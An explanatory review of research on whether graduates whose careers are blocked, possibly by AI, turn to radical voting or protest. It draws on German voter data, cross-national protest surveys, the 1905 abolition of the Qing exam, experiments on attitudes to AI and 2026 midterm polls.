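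Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* sets out three assumptions behind the idea of an American underclass: AI keeps improving without a pause, American developers collect most of the gains, and AI comes to dominate the economy and government strategy. Even if all three hold, Leicht sees two obstacles. First, the people at risk can still vote, and their government could tax AI companies, take them over or shut them down, so the companies have good reason to calm people's fears through policy. Second, economists haven't settled whether AI will replace workers in large numbers or rearrange their jobs, as earlier machines did. Leicht admits that both points are open to challenge. The first holds only while votes still carry weight, so a great deal depends on whether the government acts before they lose it. On this argument, graduates' anger is a safeguard, because fear of it pushes companies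 and politicians to act.

Leicht thinks countries without a leading AI developer are in more danger. If American software replaces trainees in London, the British government can't tax the developer's profits as easily as Washington can, and British voters have no say over how the company behaves. American firms can also get access to new models first. When Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model to a limited group in 2026, the group at first included no foreign firms or governments, and a few American firms had about two months' head start. Leicht expects middle-sized economies to be tempted to protect their own industries and build their own AI, and then to fall steadily behind, leaving their people comfortable by today's standards but with little influence.

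The argument depends on the newest models staying well ahead of cheaper ones, which Leicht treats as likely but unproven. It also has no deadline, so nothing that has happened by December 2026 could refute it. Junior jobs have fallen in Denmark, a small early sign that a country can lose them without having its own AI industry, although employers' use of chatbots explains at most a small part of the fall.

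## What is known about the political behaviour of disappointed graduates

People who forecast a graduate revolt assume that those who don't get the careers they expected will turn against the political system. Researchers have tested versions of that assumption among German voters, survey respondents in 84 countries and revolutionaries in imperial China. None of the disappointments they studied involved generative AI. Newer studies examine AI and politics directly, but they rarely separate graduates from everyone else.

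### German voters who fell short of expectations

Kurer and Van Staalduinen (2022), in *Disappointed Expectations*, studied "status discordance", the gap between the social position a person was brought up to expect and the one they reached. They measured position with a standard index that scores occupations by their workers' typical education and income.

Surveys rarely ask people what they expected from life, so Kurer and Van Staalduinen estimated it. Using the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey, they trained a random forest (a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees) to predict people's occupational status from childhood circumstances and personal characteristics, including age, sex, migration background, school grades at 15, and their father's job and education. For each person in the 2018 survey, they subtracted the score of the actual job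 from the predicted score to get the person's discordance. If a doctor's son has a predicted score of 65 and works in a job that scores 50, his discordance is 15, or about one standard deviation.

The estimate seems to measure something real. People who fell short of their predicted status were less satisfied with their lives, and the link was about as strong as that between income and satisfaction. The survey had also asked some respondents at 17 what job they hoped for, and a measure based on those answers agreed well with the one based on predicted status.

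Kurer and Van Staalduinen then compared discordance with how about 5,900 people behaved in the 2017 federal election, among people of similar age, education and income:

| Behaviour | Change for each standard deviation of discordance |
|---|---|
| Didn't vote | +1.1 percentage points |
| Voted for a radical party | +1.8 |
| Voted for a mainstream party | −2.7 |
| Felt close to no party | +2.2 |

About 14% of people voted for a radical party, either Die Linke on the left or the AfD on the right. Among 1,000 people who fell one standard deviation short, we would expect about 18 extra radical voters and 11 extra abstainers. That matters in a close election, but most disappointed people behaved much as they would have anyway.

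The figures cover one election and don't prove that disappointment caused the votes. The analysis also doesn't control for the status of a person's current job, so some of the link could come from doing low-status work, whatever the person had expected.

### Which way disappointed graduates lean

Among Germans who had fallen short, graduates were much less likely than non-graduates to turn to the radical right. They seemed to lean towards the radical left instead, but the estimate is too imprecise to be sure. The pattern was similar for family background, with falling short associated with more support for the radical right among people whose fathers had low- or middle-skilled jobs, and with more support for the radical left only among those whose fathers had high-status jobs. Kurer and Van Staalduinen warn against overstating these differences.

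Their explanation is that the two groups want different things. The children of factory workers may want to bring back an economy in which people without degrees had secure jobs. The children of lawyers and doctors did well out of the old system's promise of education, so a party that wants to change the economic system has more to offer them.

Women whose careers fell short of what was predicted for them were hardly more likely to vote for a radical party. This fits poorly with Kotkin's forecast that young women with humanities degrees will be at the centre of an angry new class. However, the predictions were based on fathers' careers, and women may compare themselves with their mothers.

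Graduates were also less likely to fall short of their predicted status, partly because the researchers based the prediction on people's childhoods and not on their degrees. An electrician's daughter who qualifies as a lawyer but ends up in a modest office job may have exceeded her predicted status, although she is the kind of frustrated aspirant Turchin worries about. The study is more likely to count a lawyer's son in the same job as having fallen short.

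Kurer and Van Staalduinen suggest that the political disruption could fade as younger people grow up expecting less. If so, AI might disappoint students who chose their degrees before 2022 more than those choosing now, after years of headlines about junior jobs.

### Education, weak job markets and protest

Organising a demonstration takes more time and skill than voting. Filipe Campante and Davin Chor argue that education makes people better at both work and politics, so how they use their education depends partly on what work pays. An unemployed graduate gives up much less income by spending a week on a protest than a well-paid one does. This would make educated people more likely to protest in a bad job market even if they were no angrier than anyone else.

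Campante and Chor (2011), in *The People Want the Fall of the Regime*, used the World Values Survey, which has asked people in 84 countries about their political activities. They predicted each person's place in the national income distribution from education, age, occupation and other characteristics, then calculated how far the person's actual place fell below it. Education was more strongly linked to demonstrating, occupying buildings and joining boycotts among people who earned less than predicted. This pattern did not appear for signing petitions or discussing politics, and it appeared for voting in only some versions of the analysis.

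The effect was fairly large. When income fell short by one standard deviation, or about two tenths of the income distribution, the gap in protest activity between university graduates and people who hadn't finished primary school widened by about a quarter of a standard deviation. That comparison covers the whole range of education, so the difference between graduates and people who finished only secondary school would be much smaller. The protest score counts people who said they might demonstrate as well as those who had.

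Campante and Chor's result doesn't depend on youth, because age made no consistent difference once they controlled for education. They don't claim to have proved cause and effect. Someone who cares more about politics than money might both earn less and protest more, although it is less clear why this would be especially true of educated people.

*Why was the Arab World Poised for Revolution?* applies the same reasoning to whole countries. Eight of the twenty countries where schooling grew most between 1980 and 2010 belonged to the Arab League, and several of them, including Tunisia and Egypt, also had weak job markets. Across 40 countries, people with at least some secondary education were more willing to demonstrate where schooling had grown quickly, but only if unemployment was also high.

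The Tunisian street vendor whose self-immolation in December 2010 set off the Arab Spring was not a graduate, but was rumoured to be one. Campante and Chor think the rumour spread because so many Tunisian graduates were frustrated about jobs. In an Egyptian poll taken after President Mubarak resigned, 64% of those who had joined the protests gave living standards or a lack of jobs as their main reason, and 19% gave a lack of democracy. The countries with major uprisings had seen rapid growth in the share of people aged 25 to 39, who were past student age and trying to establish careers. The share aged 15 to 24 had fallen in some of these countries, including Tunisia.

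Campante and Chor identified 27 countries with both large gains in schooling and high unemployment. Of the 19 outside the Middle East, most of them democracies, 13 changed their leader between 2005 and 2009, compared with two of the eight in the Middle East. Discontented voters in a democracy can remove a government at the next election, which may be why similar conditions led to uprisings in Tunisia and Egypt but not in most of the other countries.

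### When China closed its route to the elite

For more than 1,300 years, Chinese governments used a civil service exam to choose officials and a wider privileged class. The Qing dynasty abolished the exam in September 1905 and fell after the revolution of 1911. *Elite Recruitment and Political Stability* (Bai and Jia, 2015) tests whether abolishing the exam contributed to the dynasty's fall. Among studies of blocked careers and politics, it comes closest to testing what happens when people lose their way into an elite.

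Each of 262 prefectures, the administrative areas below the provinces, had a quota of candidates who could pass the entry-level exam. Quotas hardly changed over time, so some prefectures had many more elite openings per person than others, and lost more when the exam was abolished. Bai and Jia traced where 1,277 members of revolutionary organisations came from and compared prefectures before and after the exam ended.

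Before September 1905, a prefecture's quota had no relation to how many revolutionaries it produced. Afterwards, one standard deviation more places per head (roughly twice as many) raised the probability that people from a prefecture joined the revolutionaries by 7.7 percentage points, nearly half the average probability over the period. Prefectures with larger quotas were also about five percentage points more likely to have an early uprising in 1911. They hadn't been more prone to the Boxer Rebellion of 1899–1901, which had nothing to do with the exam, so they don't seem to have been more rebellious in general.

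Bai and Jia's evidence best fitted the idea that ordinary people who had hoped to enter the elite were reacting to the loss of that chance. They also considered whether the dynasty had become weaker, whether people who had already passed the exam were defending their status, and whether students had brought revolutionary ideas home from abroad. Students who had studied abroad did contribute to the revolution, but before the abolition as well as after it.

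This is good evidence that blocking a route to the elite can help to bring down a government, because it records who took part in a revolution rather than survey answers. But Bai and Jia only know where the revolutionaries came from, and don't know whether they had been preparing for the exam. The change also closed the main route in a single month, which is far more drastic than anything AI has done to junior hiring, and people in Qing China had few peaceful ways to object.

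The registers listed only 1,277 revolutionaries in a country of several hundred million people, and a survey of 6,000 voters would almost certainly miss a group that small. So the modest effects in Germany don't rule out Turchin's idea that a few frustrated, capable people could lead a much larger movement.

### Turchin's index in other countries

Turchin's index of political stress should work outside the United States if his theory is general. Stachowiak and Pasek (2025), in *Political Stress Index of Poland*, found that it matched the fall of communism in 1989 very closely. It showed no sign of an approaching revolt today, whether they estimated the size of the elite with Turchin's equations or counted managers, doctors, lawyers and similar professionals in official statistics.

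The equations worked badly. Turchin's rule that the elite grows whenever workers' relative pay is low put 93% of Poles in the elite in the 1990s. When Stachowiak and Pasek adjusted the starting point to give a sensible figure for today, the elite's past share of the population came out below zero. They also found that small changes in the settings greatly changed the results, and that the elite term dominates the index. They think the index still has some predictive power but needs repair.

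Poland also had a large group of people in their twenties around 2006, which should have added to the pressure for revolution, but none followed. Stachowiak and Pasek suggest that many of them had emigrated after the country joined the European Union in 2004. Forecasts of a revolt rarely allow for the possibility that discontented graduates will emigrate.

Salerno, Vidal and Andrieu, in *Beyond circumstances*, built an index of the same kind for France from 1950 to 2023. Such indices track whole countries, so even an accurate one couldn't show that disappointed graduates caused the unrest. Persuasion's *There Is No Surplus Elite in America* accepts that a gap between graduates' expectations and their jobs has destabilised other countries, such as India in the 1970s and Egypt in the 2000s, but denies that the United States has a surplus elite.

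### What people think when they hear that AI will take jobs

AI could affect politics before it affects many careers, because people expect it to affect jobs. Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026), in *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, analysed a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. In most of these countries, a majority thought AI destroys more jobs than it creates. People who thought so were less satisfied with democracy and less involved in politics.

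To find out whether the belief causes the dissatisfaction, the researchers ran experiments in Britain and the United States. Some participants read about a future in which AI replaces workers, and others about one in which it creates jobs. The first group reported less trust in democratic institutions and less willingness to get involved in political decisions about AI, according to the University of Vienna, where two of the researchers work.

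The university's summary doesn't give the size of the effect or report graduates' results separately. The participants read opposite stories, so some of the difference in trust could come from the hopeful story raising it. Reading one short text is also very different from spending a year failing to find a job. The direction of the effect is still interesting, because people who lose interest in politics are unlikely to organise a revolt.

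In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) examined whether people were willing to act. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI from an invented politician, or no statement. Even among those who read none, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64% wanted politicians to intervene.

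The pessimistic statement raised support for intervention by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. But people who read the optimistic or balanced statement were about three points less willing to sign a petition on the subject than people who read nothing. Battiston and colleagues think this may help explain why parties have said so little about AI, since talking about it changes people's opinions without making them more politically active.

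Participants could also sign a real petition on Change.org. About 43% said they would sign one, but only about 3% did. Just over half of the signatures went to a petition that supported both the technology and protection for workers. Studies that measure only intentions may therefore greatly overstate how many people will act.

Warnings about people's own jobs may have different effects from general stories. Battiston and colleagues cite an experiment by Anelli and others in which workers watched videos of a language model doing their most common task. The videos affected their support for taxes on automation and for regulating AI, but not for redistribution in general.

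### What people think after using AI

In *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia had people use AI instead of reading about it. In July 2023, 1,041 working-age British adults with ChatGPT accounts did three office tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging two opposing arguments and answering questions about a difficult text. The researchers encouraged about half of them to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to.

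Using ChatGPT didn't make people feel that their own jobs were at greater risk. They became more positive about AI and less keen on government limits on it, but they also supported more generous social policies and placed themselves further to the left.

Haslberger and colleagues had predicted that people would move left because they feared for themselves. They now suggest that participants expected to benefit from AI but worried about others who might lose out. This is plausible, but the explanation was not part of their registered plan, so it needs a separate test. Participants answered right after about half an hour of tasks, so the experiment can't show whether the change lasted. They also used a much weaker chatbot than people have now, and someone who saw a 2026 agent do a whole day's work might be less confident.

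The study gives people who forecast graduate anger a reason to consider a milder possibility, in which successful professionals support help for graduates who can't start their careers and no one becomes a revolutionary.

### AI exposure and votes

Researchers have also compared actual votes and party preferences in places or occupations with different levels of AI exposure. Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025), in *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, used American election results. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and *How does AI automation impact workers’ political behaviour?* use European data, and the three reach different conclusions:

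| Study | Where | Measure of AI | Who gained where AI mattered more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antoniades and colleagues | US counties, 2020 and 2024 presidential elections | Vacancies for AI jobs relative to unemployment | Democrats |
| *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* | Western Europe | AI exposure of a person's occupation | Mainstream right, while the left and populist right lost |
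| *How does AI automation impact workers’ political behaviour?* | 26 European countries | Overlap between AI patents and an occupation's tasks | Radical right |

The American result is mostly about economic growth. In counties where AI created more vacancies, the Democratic share of the vote rose relative to other counties, by 3.4 percentage points for each standard deviation. Antoniades and colleagues attribute this partly to moderate voters rewarding the party in power for a strong local economy, and partly to educated workers, who tend to vote Democratic, moving in. A strong local economy might also have helped a Republican president. The shift is also very large for a rise of about 0.1% in the share of vacancies that involve AI. Places with many AI jobs differ from others in many ways, and the researchers' checks may not have accounted for all these differences.

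The European studies disagree about how workers in occupations exposed to AI respond politically. The first argues that these workers expect AI to raise their pay, so they see less need for redistribution. The second argues that they lose trust in politics and blame migrants for their difficulties. It uses data from waves 8 to 10 of the European Social Survey, which finished before ChatGPT's release, so it can't show how people reacted to generative AI. Different measures of exposure might also explain part of the disagreement.

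None of the three studies isolates graduates who failed to get a first job. The European studies assign exposure to AI by occupation, which someone who has never worked doesn't have. The American study uses county averages, which could hide the votes of disappointed history graduates in a county with many new AI jobs. Antoniades and colleagues cite work by Inglese suggesting that young people's preferences may move left, if anything, in response to AI.

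### Polls and the 2026 midterm elections

Well-paid Americans are the most hopeful about AI at work. In a 2026 poll by the liberal group Groundwork Collaborative and Ipsos, reported by Semafor, four in ten workers earning at least $100,000 expected AI to improve their jobs, compared with 19% of those earning under $50,000. White-collar workers were also more likely to use AI. This doesn't look like an elite turning against the technology, but the poll divided people by income, not by degree or age, and covered only workers, so it left out graduates still looking for a first job.

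In the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, voters, including young voters, swung against the Republicans. The AP's survey of about 80,000 voters, reported in PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), suggests that young people were less likely to back Republican House candidates than they had been to support Donald Trump in 2024. *Exit polls show young voters swinging back to Democrats* (Contreras, 2026) reports the same shift.

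Young men, young people in rural areas and young people without a college education also voted Democratic this time, unlike in 2024, according to *In Shift From 2024, Young Men, White Youth, Non-College Youth* (2026), an analysis by CIRCLE, a research centre at Tufts University. If disappointment over professional careers had been the main cause, the swing should have been concentrated among graduates. Some graduates may still have moved towards the Democrats for that reason, but their votes would be hard to identify in a swing this broad.

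Only 1% of voters said AI had decided their vote, the lowest share for any issue they named, according to Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports a pre-election survey in which the economy and living costs mattered much more to people than AI. CBS News (2026) concluded from its exit polls that economic issues had hurt the Republicans.

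The 1% probably understates the effect of AI on jobs. A graduate who has sent 400 applications without an offer might well tell a pollster that the economy decided their vote, whether or not AI was to blame. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said voters felt that the world was changing too fast for them to control, rather than being angry about any one thing AI had done.

People did act against AI when they had a specific target. Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, and voters in Buchanan's poll put AI companies alongside health insurers and drug companies as businesses that Democrats should crack down on. But a vote against a nearby data centre is weak evidence of anger about careers, since the people who live near one work in all kinds of occupations.
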